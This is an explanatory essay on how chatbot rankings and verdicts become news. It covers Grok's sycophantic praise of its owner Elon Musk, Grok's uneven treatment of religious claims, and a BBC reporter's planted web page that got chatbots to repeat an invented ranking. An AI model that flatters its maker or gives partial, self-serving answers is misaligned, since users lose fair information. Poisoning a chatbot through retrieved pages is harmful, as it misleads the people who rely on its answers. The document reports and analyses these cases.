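Recruiting Grok as an ally also makes sense only if the user expects it to impress somebody else. A Messi supporter who posts Grok's verdict may not defer to Grok, but he is betting that his opponent or the onlookers will. He seems unlikely to succeed, because his opponent can dismiss the verdict or ask again, few onlookers will see it, and some who do may discount it because it comes from Grok. People's preference for a neutral party in a dispute could help him, but only with readers who consider Grok neutral.

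### Grok as a shield

Some people may use Grok to avoid a fight. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that disputed false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and crime, and mass shootings. Half the replies made the correction in the person's own words, and half called on Grok or cited its answer. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who used their own words received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who involved Grok.

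That difference is far too large to be chance, although with 50 cases the true rate of attacks on people who involve Grok could still be as high as about 6%. The cause is harder to determine. The Grok group included people who only asked whether a claim was true, and a question is less provocative than a flat contradiction, whoever answers it. The study also required each correction to have received at least one reply. Grok's own answer could meet that requirement, so some corrections in the Grok group may have had no human replies and therefore no chance of an insult. Caramancion acknowledges that the design can't establish cause or show why people called on Grok.

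If the effect is real, it would give people a reason other than authority to attribute an opinion to AI. A user who lets Grok make the correction doesn't have to take responsibility for it, and opponents have less reason to attack the user personally. They may attack Grok instead. Mei and colleagues classed 7.9% of exchanges as criticism of Grok's behaviour, and 78% of the negative comments came in exchanges where users were also debating with it. Some called it a servant of Musk, while others said the mainstream media had captured it, often because it had tried to dispel a conspiracy theory.

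## How chatbot answers become news headlines

Most of Grok's replies on X reach very few people, but a handful become news and reach a much larger audience as headlines. Two episodes are documented well enough to compare what users asked, what Grok answered and how the press reported it. In November 2025, Grok ranked Elon Musk above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness and above other famous people in many other respects. In October 2026, it affirmed that Jesus is the Son of God.

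### Musk against everybody

BroBible's *Grok Makes Ridiculous Claim That Elon Musk Is Fitter Than LeBron James* traces the first episode to an image of Musk's physique next to the singer Billie Eilish's. One X user asked Grok to compare their fitness. Another then asked it to compare Musk with James, who at 40 was still one of the best players in the world.

Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* quotes Grok's replies. According to the first, LeBron James "dominates in raw athleticism", but Musk has the edge in "holistic fitness" because he kept up working weeks of 80 to 100 hours across his companies. When the user pressed Grok to choose, the second reply began with Musk's name and gave the reason that "true fitness measures output under chaos".

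In the earlier footballer example, player D was behind the others on both measures, so no weighting could put him first. Musk similarly trails James on any ordinary measure of fitness. Grok's reply put Musk first by adding a new measure, the ability to work very long weeks, and treating it as the most important.

Other users noticed the pattern, and eWeek's *Grok Thinks Elon Musk Beats LeBron James, Mike Tyson, Even Tom Cruise* (2025) describes them baiting the chatbot with more and more absurd comparisons. Grok answered that it would have picked Musk over the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft "without hesitation", and it rated him a better film star than Tom Cruise. According to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025), it also answered that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. When one user asked for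 the single greatest person in modern history and added "One name answer only, please", Grok replied with Musk's name and two sentences of praise.

Another user ran a small test of whether Grok's answers depended on whose opinion it was judging. He asked about the theory that a falling population brought down the Roman Empire, presenting it as Musk's opinion in one question and as Bill Gates's in another. In his screenshots, Grok agreed with the theory when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Gates. Two replies could differ by chance, but this difference matched what other people were seeing.

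On Thursday 20 November, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which he said had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model produces something its developer wanted to prevent. By then, many of Grok's replies were disappearing from X while screenshots of them spread. Moore reports for the British radio station LBC that on Friday Grok stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people. Engadget reports in *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* that xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Engadget asked about the deletions.

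Musk's explanation fits some of the prompts. Anyone who asks whether Musk would make a better communist than Stalin is hoping for a ridiculous answer, and people shared the most ridiculous ones. But the question about James was a plain comparison, and MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out that the question about the greatest person in history did not mention Musk. Asking for one name rules out a hedged answer but does not favour any particular name. Engadget also noted that the flattery began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update a few days earlier.

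According to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, xAI also changed the standing instructions that Grok receives with every question, to limit its use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. If xAI made the change in response to the episode, it must have thought something besides the users' wording was at fault. 404 Media wrote that somebody had "seemingly" reprogrammed the chatbot to treat Musk like a god. None of this proves that anyone at xAI intended the result, since a model that looks up its owner's posts could flatter him by accident.

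A comparison with other chatbots would help show how unusual Grok's answers were. Gizmodo, Engadget and eWeek reported the answers without asking a rival chatbot to name the greatest person. Many models might refuse to name one person, or might name a scientist or a statesman, but that is a guess.

### What the coverage left out

Grok's flattery was real, but news coverage left out several qualifications in its replies. The middle column of the table comes from the question or from the replies that Gizmodo quotes.

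| Comparison | Qualification | Version in the press |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | James "dominates in raw athleticism" | Musk is "More Fit Than LeBron James" (Gizmodo's headline) |
| Albert Einstein | Musk's applied intelligence "arguably surpasses pure theory" | Musk "is smarter than Albert Einstein" (Engadget) |
| Mike Tyson | At his peak, Tyson would "overwhelm Elon physically in a straight fight" | Musk "would beat" Tyson in a boxing match (The Express Tribune) |
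| Greatest person | "in modern history" | "the single greatest person in history" (MobileSyrup) |

The Tyson answer changed most. In the version Gizmodo quotes, Musk loses a straight fight and could win only by hacking the rules or bringing gadgets. A reader who knows only the short version would think Grok had predicted that Musk would win a straight fight, when it had predicted the opposite. But Grok was answering many people at once, so The Express Tribune may have been referring to a different reply.

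The Independent's headline *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* (2025) also goes beyond "modern history". It may be based on another exchange, since the article reports that Grok told Washington Post journalists that Musk was the world's top human. A headline can merge answers to several questions, and readers then can't tell what the chatbot was asked.

Losing the qualifications did not change the story much, because they were weak to begin with. Adding "arguably" does little to make the claim that Musk is cleverer than Einstein more defensible. When one user asked a crude question about the bodies of Musk and the actor Willem Dafoe, Grok replied that the facts were neither public nor verifiable, which made the question "speculative at best", and then declared Musk the winner "unequivocally". A caveat like that barely limits the claim, so an editor could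 cut it and still give readers a fair idea of the answer.

### Why the answers brought ridicule

The visible reaction to Grok's opinion of Musk's fitness was mockery. 404 Media reported that people on several platforms were "dunking on" Musk and Grok, and BroBible advised its readers to "consider the source" the next time somebody cited Grok in a debate. This suggests that attribution to an AI doesn't give an opinion much authority by itself, since otherwise some people should have come away thinking better of Musk's fitness.

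Part of the reason is that readers could judge the answer. Almost everybody who follows sport knows roughly how fit LeBron James is, and the thread began with a picture of Musk. In Antoniou's model, the source matters little when readers have a precise impression of the answer, and here they had a precise impression that it was terrible. The model also implies that the mockery is weak evidence of how readers treat answers to questions on which they have no clear impression, such as which of two forgotten composers was better.

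Grok's answer also praised its owner, which is one of the plainest signs of bias, and Goldman includes such signs in his list of ways to judge an expert. EssentiallySports wrote that the fans' experiment had proved Grok "not very objective towards its creator". The episode gave people reason to doubt both the accuracy and the impartiality that the machine heuristic leads them to assume.

Gizmodo, Engadget and The Independent all put Grok's name or Musk's in the headline, usually both, which helped readers see the conflict of interest. "AI names Elon Musk the greatest person in modern history" would have described the same reply but hidden what readers most needed to know about the source, that Musk's company made it. Naming the product is essential when its maker has a stake in the answer, and merely helpful when it doesn't, as in an article about footballers. Readers who see only "AI says"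 can't tell whether the maker has a stake.

Repetition also mattered. One reply in favour of Musk might have been an oddity, or even an interesting argument about what fitness means. When Musk won every contest, people stopped reading the arguments and looked for the cause. They could see the pattern because the exchanges were public and anyone could add a test within minutes, whereas a person who asks the same question in a private chat sees only one answer.

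The ridicule depends partly on the expectation that chatbots should be fair. A Musk employee who called his boss a genius would not make the news. Two days before his explanation, Musk had boasted that "Grok is maximally truth-seeking", which made the contrast funnier. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a security and trust initiative at Cornell Tech, told the Washington Post that the posts were an amusing reminder of a serious matter, that no AI tool is "unbiased".

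His point suggests that the cases nobody laughs at are more worrying. If Grok had ranked Musk third among living engineers, behind two people most readers had never heard of, few would have noticed, and those who did would have had to ask many questions and compare Grok with other products to show that the ranking was biased. The episode shows that people reject an AI's verdict when it is absurd and self-serving, but not how they respond to a mild bias in a plausible list.

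### An image with the gods removed

The second episode began on 1 October 2026, when an X user asked Grok to remove the false gods from a picture. The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026) describes the original, which had 14 million views, as showing Jesus in a crowd that included Thor from the Marvel films, Kratos from the God of War video games, Egyptian and Aztec deities, the founders of other world religions, and Satan. Grok posted an image of Jesus alone, with his hand raised, and the word "Done".

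The exact wording of the request is slightly uncertain. The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) paraphrases it as a request to remove "the false gods" and reports that the post has since been deleted. RELEVANT's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026) quotes the words "fake gods". Grok's explanation also refers to "the fake gods", so the user probably wrote that.

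Either version assumes that some of the figures are fake gods and leaves Grok to decide which. Grok could have refused, asked what the user meant, or removed only Thor and Kratos, who appeared in the picture as characters from entertainment franchises. By producing an edited picture, it classified every figure as a fake god or not. An edited image also has no room for a qualification. In the paragraph about James, Grok at least conceded his athleticism, whereas the picture of Jesus showed only the result.

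When a user asked why Jesus was still in the image, Grok answered that the request was to remove the fake gods and "Jesus did not qualify." In another reply, it called him a historical figure with "strong contemporary attestation" whose claim to divinity had launched the world's largest religion, and contrasted him with the "purely mythological" figures in the image.

That argument confuses whether Jesus existed with whether he was divine. Almost all historians accept that he existed, as Grok correctly told a user who denied it, citing Paul, Josephus and Tacitus. Christians, Muslims, Jews and atheists accept the same historical record but disagree about whether he was divine. The argument also does not explain the picture, because Grok had removed the founders of other religions, who were historical people too, along with Thor.

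Grok judged an Islamic claim and a Christian one by different standards. When the political commentator Chad Felix Greene asked whether it affirmed that Muhammad travelled from Mecca to Jerusalem on a winged creature, it answered no, saying the story rests "solely on Islamic texts without independent historical corroboration". Yet it accepted the resurrection, citing "the biblical record" and evidence for an empty tomb, although the accounts of the empty tomb come from Christian texts. A believer may have good reasons for treating the two claims differently, but Grok's replies gave none.

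The most quoted sentence, "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God", was an answer to a leading question. Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as "Son of God"* reports that a user asked whether Grok confessed "that Jesus is the Son of God" and believed "that God raised him from the dead". The wording resembles a verse in Paul's letter to the Romans about how a person is saved. Grok replied "Yes" and affirmed both claims in nearly the same words. Someone who sees only the quoted sentence would naturally think the wording was Grok's own, but the user had supplied most of it.

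### The disclaimer and the headlines

Grok did add a disclaimer, but not in that reply. Christianity Daily's last paragraph quotes Grok as saying it has "no personal faith, soul, or capacity for religious commitment". Grok also wrote that affirming the historical evidence "does not make me a Christian". The article doesn't date these statements, so they may have come after the first headlines, too late for the earliest reporters to include.

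The Catholic Herald published its story on the afternoon of 2 October. The headline said that Grok had affirmed the divinity of Christ, which is a fair description of what Grok wrote. But the opening sentence said that Grok had "declared its belief" in that divinity, which the disclaimer directly contradicts. Affirming a statement only means endorsing it, while a belief needs somebody to hold it, so the change in wording presented a chatbot's output as something like a religious conversion.

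Other outlets chose different verbs for the same replies. The Christian Post wrote that Grok "confessed" that Jesus is King of kings, while Christianity Daily, quoting the same words, wrote that Grok "stated" it. *AI Model 'Affirms' the Gospel and Doubles Down* (Rate, 2026) puts the verb in quotation marks, which signals some doubt about whether a model can affirm anything, but it also replaces Grok's name with "AI Model".

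IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) handled the disclaimer best. The headline omits it, but the line underneath says that Grok "had no personal faith or religious commitment", so a reader who opens the article sees the claim and the disclaimer together. In most places where people see links, though, the headline is the largest text and the second line may be shortened or missing.

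None of these headlines was false, but the main thing they left out was the question the user had asked. Readers would have learned much more from "Grok affirms Jesus is the Son of God after a user asks it to confess", though it would have been a less interesting story. Several headlines also mentioned historical evidence, which presented the chatbot as an impartial reader of the record and made a question of faith sound like an empirical one.

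The response also differed from the one in 2025. The Christian Post describes both celebration and outrage. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck reposted the image with the words "Based Grok is back (yes this is real)", where "based" is slang for admirably unafraid of what others think. The people celebrating seem mostly to have agreed with Grok already, so they were treating it more as an ally whose agreement seemed worth announcing than as an authority to defer to. A Christian who posts the reply may expect it to impress a doubter, but nothing in the coverage shows that it persuaded one.

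Grok gave a partial answer in both episodes, so the audience probably explains the different reactions more than the attribution does. Few of Musk's admirers already believed he was fitter than LeBron James, whereas more than two billion people already believed what Grok wrote about Jesus.

### Altman's warning

On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he was "very uncomfortable" about people ascribing to AI models "religious force or a surrender of human judgment". He called it "a real safety issue". He did not mention Grok, Jesus or any specific event.

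In *OpenAI's Altman*, an Axios article published the same day as Altman's post, Berkowitz (2026) interpreted the post as a veiled shot at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Earlier that week, the New York Times had reported that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah was meeting religious leaders to discuss whether models might be conscious and how to give them morals. Berkowitz's article doesn't mention Grok.

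Four days later, The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026) said in its headline that the warning came "after Grok affirms Jesus is Son of God". The article acknowledges that Altman did not say what had prompted him, and that some people thought it was the report about Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) followed the next day with a similar headline and acknowledged in a photo caption that Altman had not given a reason. The word "after" gives the order of events correctly, but most readers will take it to mean "because of".

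Altman's own words went through much the same process as Grok's, and the headline left out a qualification that was in the article. But Altman could be asked what he meant and would remain responsible for the answer, whereas another user who asks Grok what it meant will get newly generated text that may not match the first reply.

Altman's phrase "a surrender of human judgment" is close to the pre-emption thesis about authority. The label experiments found little sign that the words "written by AI" produce such a surrender on average, though none of them tested religion. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiments are more worrying, but the danger there seems to be how easily moral advice sways people, whoever gives it. Altman offered no evidence in his post, and he had a commercial interest if his target was Anthropic.

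### The routine version

Most stories of this kind are less dramatic. A writer on a sports or entertainment site asks a chatbot to pick the greatest footballer, guitarist or film, then reports that AI has "named" or "crowned" a winner. The article needs no interviews or data, and fans reliably argue about the result.

Headlines that say a chatbot "named" or "crowned" a winner borrow their verbs from awards. Bodies that give awards usually have members, a procedure and some record of the vote, so an angry fan can find out who was responsible. A chatbot's pick has none of these, and may be only the most likely continuation of one prompt at one time. Critics of Grok used the same verbs as a joke, as when eWeek described users watching it "crown" Musk, but ordinary articles about footballers use them seriously.

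A headline can omit a caveat that the article includes. In January 2025, ten months before Grok's praise for its owner, Fortune ran the headline "Is Elon Musk a good person? His Grok AI says no" (Morris, 2025). Grok's reply was a long list of complaints about Musk, but it ended by acknowledging that some people see him as a visionary and that whether he is "bad" is "subjective" and depends on a person's priorities regarding ethics, business practices and his effect on society. The reply, as quoted in Fortune (2025), is a fairly good description of a ranking question, since it covers some of the criteria and the fact that people weigh them differently.

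Headlines reported in January that Grok considered Musk a bad person, and in November that it considered him the greatest human in history. Both reported real output, but the model had changed in between and the questions were different. Someone who read only the headlines would miss this, because "Grok says" leaves out the model version and the question, and "AI says" makes them impossible to recover.

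Sometimes the person asking tells the model to leave out caveats. The investment firm Deepwater tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on opinions and unknowns, and pushed the models for "one, concise answer" without considerations and options. This is a sensible way to make answers easy to compare, but a reader who sees only the answers can't tell whether a model was confident or just following an instruction to be brief.

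The answer that gets reported also depends on how many times the question was asked, which articles of this kind have little reason to mention. The invented model from earlier names Messi 60% of the time, Pelé 30% and Maradona 10%, so a writer who asks once has a 40% chance of reporting somebody other than its usual choice. A writer who wants a surprise can ask ten times in fresh chats, which gives about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting Maradona at least once. If 50 people ask once each, the chance that at least one of them gets Maradona is more than 99%, and that answer makes the most interesting screenshot.

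A better article would give, in two sentences, the product and version, the date, the exact prompt and the number of tries. A headline such as "ChatGPT picks Messi as the greatest, but calls it a matter of opinion" would keep the most important caveat in a few extra words and still give fans something to argue about.

It is unclear how much harm the cruder version does. Most readers have no decision to make that depends on the answer, and many will recognise the article as a game. The closest experiment, by Hoq and colleagues, used ChatGPT's assessments of fact, and a reader who trusts ChatGPT on whether something happened may still ignore its opinion of footballers. No published experiment appears to have compared people's responses to "AI names Messi the greatest" with their responses to the same headline crediting a critic or a poll, though such a study would be cheap to run.

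### From prompt to share

A caveat can be lost at five points between a user's question and the final reader: the prompt, the full answer, the screenshot, the headline and the share. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one (another invented figure), it would reach the end 0.8⁵ of the time, or about one time in three. In practice the chances are linked, because a caveat in the same sentence as the verdict is harder to remove at every stage than one in the last paragraph.

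The prompt determines whether a chatbot's answer includes a caveat that a headline could leave out. "One name answer only" rules out a caveat, and a leading question, such as the one about confessing Jesus, also supplies the wording of the verdict. No study seems to have counted how often the prompts behind news stories do this, and counting would be difficult because many articles don't print the prompts.

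**The full answer** is the last stage at which the chatbot can add a caveat. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. 81% of news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release did, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that journalists mostly repeat claims as strongly as they receive them. If journalists treat a chatbot's answer like a press release, an answer without caveats will probably lead to an article without them, since a writer on deadline is unlikely to add what the model left out.

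The comparison has limits. A press officer writes a release to get coverage for the university, whereas a chatbot's answer usually isn't written to attract any. Science reporters can also check a press release against the paper, but they have no paper to check a chatbot's choice of footballer against.

**The screenshot** separates one answer from its thread. It may cut off the question, the later replies or the end of a long paragraph, where Grok's remark that the issue was "subjective" appeared in January 2025. But a screenshot can also preserve evidence. After the replies about Musk vanished from X, people could still see from images and quotations that Grok had first conceded James's athleticism. The screenshot is probably the least studied of the five stages. Researchers can count the replies that Grok's account posts, but pictures of those replies are scattered across platforms, and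 nobody seems to have measured how many omit the prompt or a caveat. Developers can still design answers so that cropping does less damage.

A headline has room for perhaps a dozen words, and it influences even people who read on. In *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what readers remembered or inferred from an article, even though the article contained the correct information. IBTimes UK's second line may therefore only partly correct its headline.

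Editors might reply that caveats bore people. An experimental paper by Lewis Bott and colleagues (2019), *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, found that readers noticed the caution and were no less interested. But it concerned science news, in which readers expect some uncertainty. The result may not carry over to a story about the greatest guitarist of all time, where readers may want a name and find the caveat tiresome.

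Sharing a story exposes its headline to people who will never see the article. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere, and political links dominated the data. Still, if people share chatbot stories in a similar way, most of those who pass a story on will not have read a disclaimer in its last paragraph, where Christianity Daily put Grok's.

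No study appears to have measured this for stories about chatbot answers. The rate could be higher than for other news, because a headline like "AI crowns Messi" seems to contain the whole story and gives people less reason to click. It could also be lower if an absurd claim makes people curious, as the claim that Elon Musk was fitter than LeBron James presumably did for many readers.

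## What determines who comes first in a chatbot's ranking

In February 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI named BBC reporter Thomas Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), Germain explains that he wrote the ranking himself, on his own website, in about 20 minutes. He called it "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", put himself first and cited the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he was following up a tip, his site gets little traffic, and people are apparently using the same trick all over the internet.

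### Rankings that come from a search

When asked a question like this, a chatbot connected to a search engine turns it into a search query and retrieves a few pages. The system gives the model the question and text from those pages, and the model writes a continuation. Names in the retrieved text become much more probable in the answer than training alone would have made them. No step requires anyone to check whether South Dakota held a contest.

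On a popular question, the retrieved pages will often disagree, so an invented list has to compete with real ones. But hardly anybody had wondered which technology journalist could eat the most hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which made it easy to dominate. Germain's page was probably the only one that addressed the question, so even a system that summarised its search results faithfully would have repeated his claim.

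The chatbots also changed who seemed to be making the claim. "According to Thomas Germain's website, the best hot-dog eater is Thomas Germain" would have fooled almost nobody. When a chatbot restates the claim as its own answer, readers see the product's name instead of the author's. A link to the page helps only the few people who open it. When Grok ranked Musk first, readers could at least see that his company had made Grok, but someone who asks a chatbot for the best accountant in town may not know that the accountant wrote the page the answer came from.

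The hot-dog question had a fairly clear criterion, the number of hot dogs eaten, and Germain invented the evidence. An author with a stake in the ranking could also influence it without lying, by choosing the criterion. Suppose a company that makes the lightest running shoe publishes a list of the best running shoes, ordered by weight, and every figure in it is accurate. A chatbot that repeated the order without mentioning weight would be presenting the company's choice of criterion as its own opinion.

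Grok had a different answer by 25 February, according to a reader's comment under *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. The quoted answer calls Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, describes his page as deliberately fake, and states that chatbots picked it up in about 24 hours. One pasted answer is weak evidence, but it is consistent with chatbots relying on search results. Journalists had written about the hoax by then, so a search would have found their articles as well as Germain's page, and a chatbot could correct itself without getting better at spotting invented contests. The speed also suggests that the trick worked through retrieval, despite the post's title, because developers take far longer than a day to train a model on new text and release it.

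Most false or self-serving lists will never get this treatment, because their authors don't write BBC articles about them.

### Asking again, and asking in another order

Rankings that depend on retrieval can change whenever somebody publishes or deletes a page. They would vary even if no page changed, because the software draws names at random. If the invented model names Messi first 60% of the time, Pelé 30% and Maradona 10%, two separate answers start with the same name 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

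Full lists are less stable than first places. Suppose the model picks second place from the two remaining names, keeping their original proportions. It then produces the order Messi, Pelé, Maradona 45% of the time and Pelé, Messi, Maradona 26% of the time, with the other four orders making up the rest. Two lists match exactly only about 30% of the time. Ten names can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so an exact repeat of a top ten would be surprising unless the model strongly favoured one order.

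Finding out how strong a favourite is also takes many tries. In about 90% of sets of ten answers, this model would name Messi between four and eight times. A person who got eight might think the matter was nearly settled, while another who got four might think Messi wasn't the favourite at all. Estimating his share to within ten percentage points takes about 92 answers.

The order in which the user lists the options can also matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Swapping the order of a pair changed the probability a model gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. A model that gave a proposal 60% in one order could give it 35% in the other, which would reverse its choice. Models with larger swings tended to agree less with experts.

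Researchers usually deal with this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. But the average can hide what a model is doing. Imagine two models that each face 100 choices in both orders, where experts have marked one option of each pair as better:

| Model | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has firm preferences, which match the experts' half the time | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
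| Always picks the option listed first | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Two models can both score 50% even when only one of them has preferences about the options. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports the outcomes separately for 14 models on Taste-Bench, a set of choices that come up during long research and engineering projects. The models averaged 50.9% and 50.8% on the two sets of research choices, about what they would get by guessing between two options. They averaged 58.1% on one set of engineering choices and 35.9% on the other, so the research choices were harder than only one of the engineering sets.

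In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 choices between possible next steps from 19 recent machine learning papers and controlled for order. A model could agree with the papers' authors, consistently prefer the other option, or change its choice. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, so they count consistent disagreement as a preference, not a mistake. These disagreements mostly persisted when the prompt changed, and different models often shared them.

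So models can have stable preferences, and not every ranking is random. These experiments also don't show how much order matters for footballers. "Messi or Ronaldo?" and "Ronaldo or Messi?" might get the same answer every time, since people have written far more about those two than about any research proposal, and order has less effect on a model with a strong favourite. A user who plans to post the answer can ask the question in both orders first.

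### How ChatGPT ranks places

A stable ranking can still be biased. In *The Silicon Gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) audited ChatGPT with 20.3 million queries about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. The questions included which country is safer and where people are more beautiful. The answers systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026).

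Audits of this kind need many queries because they compare cities in pairs. The American part covered 91 cities with populations over 250,000, according to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026). Comparing every pair once takes 4,095 questions per trait, and comparing each pair in both orders takes 8,190. The traits in the audit ranged from food quality to governance and business climate.

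Kerche and colleagues sort the biases they found into five types, which they call availability, pattern, averaging, trope and proxy. Availability probably matters most for rankings in general. Euronews (2026) reports that ChatGPT tended to rank countries higher when it had more information about them.

A chatbot may rank one thing above another because more has been written about it, even when opinion of both is equally favourable. Suppose 10,000 articles discuss the food in one city and 100 discuss the food in another, and 70% of the articles about each city are favourable. The training text then contains 7,000 favourable articles about the first city and 70 about the second, which could easily make the first city's name a more probable continuation of "The best food is in". Messi may benefit in the same way. He played in the age of social media, while Alfredo Di Stéfano retired in 1966,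 so a model has probably seen much more praise of Messi, regardless of how much each player deserves.

A ranking that favours rich countries can still be accurate. Many rich countries have low murder rates, and an accurate safety ranking would put those countries near the top too. A researcher would have to compare ChatGPT's order with crime figures to separate bias from accuracy. There are no comparable figures for beauty, and it is hard to see what that ranking could reflect except who has written about whom, and how.

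ChatGPT gave San Francisco high marks for its food and low marks for trust in government, sense of community and the attractiveness of its residents. It also ranked the city first for prevalence of drug use, a claim that health statistics could test. But the city's drug problem gets heavy press coverage, which might have put San Francisco first whether or not it has the most drug use.

These details come from Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026), and its headline is a small example of the problem the researchers were studying. The article explains that they collected the rankings as evidence of stereotypes, but someone who saw only the headline and the list would have seen those stereotypes presented as ChatGPT's views. The verb "thinks" also suggests a settled opinion, when the ranking summarises an enormous number of separate answers and perhaps no user had ever received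 that list from ChatGPT.

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias of this kind is intrinsic to generative AI and can't simply be corrected, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one company's product. Euronews notes that ChatGPT's rankings may change as OpenAI updates it. Such changes would show whether developers can at least reduce the bias.

The audit also used only English prompts. Asking in Portuguese changes which answers are probable, because the model learned Portuguese partly from different writers, and a connected search engine may return different pages. Pelé might well rank higher in Portuguese than in English.

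### Agreement with experts

Researchers can test a model's judgment on questions without an answer key by comparing its choices with experts'. Baig, Joren and Benton did this for AI safety research, where people often have to decide whether an idea is worth months of work long before they see any results. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

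The experts initially disagreed so much that there was almost no consensus for a model to match. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Among revised scores given with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers' scores favour the same proposal 77% of the time. A more common method, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

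The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when given more computing time for reasoning, which is some evidence that its score wasn't all luck.

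Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. The lowest score, about 41%, may be bad luck, since the test was small. If it persisted on new pairs, it would be more interesting than a score at chance, because the model's choices would consistently run against the experts' and anyone could beat chance by reversing them.

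The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about one in four right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A model can evidently understand both proposals and still choose differently from the experts because it gives one criterion too much weight, much as changing the weight on a player's peak changes who comes first.

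The experts also disagreed about how to weight the criteria. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and traced 21% of the disagreements to how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Another 23% came from different expectations about outcomes, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 17% arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Discussion can quickly clear up a misreading, but it is less obvious that it should settle how much novelty matters, since two researchers who come to agree on that may only have become more alike in what they value.

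The comparison with humans may be unfair to the models in some ways. The experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the experts or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also had no discussion stage. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals for quality before the experts saw them, which would have removed most of the weaknesses that a language model can recognise and left pairs that differ in ways models find hard to see. A model would probably do much better at sorting good proposals from terrible ones.

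Another test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. It then had models choose between the papers' core ideas in pairs, and used the chess rating system to turn each model's choices into a ranking. It measured a model's taste by how closely the model's ranking correlated with the citation ranking. But citations partly measure fashion and fame, so a judge with excellent taste might do badly on this test.

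Some judgments about research are easier to test, because somebody can run the experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' taste in experimental research against a baseline set by human experts. No experiment can show whether trophies should count for more than dribbling, so even beating the experts on *TasteVal* would be a reason to trust a model's judgment about experiments but not its ranking of footballers.

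### A guide to consensus

People who pass on a chatbot's rankings could reply that they never considered it an expert. A model has learned from far more published opinion than anyone could read, so its answer may be a fair summary of what people think. Such a summary would help someone new to football choose which players to watch without a week of reading.

The results from *TASTE* don't refute this. Opus 4.6 had just written those proposals, so the models had no published opinions to summarise and had to judge for themselves. When asked about the greatest footballer, they can draw on decades of argument. A chatbot could therefore be bad at judging new proposals but good at summarising what people think of footballers.

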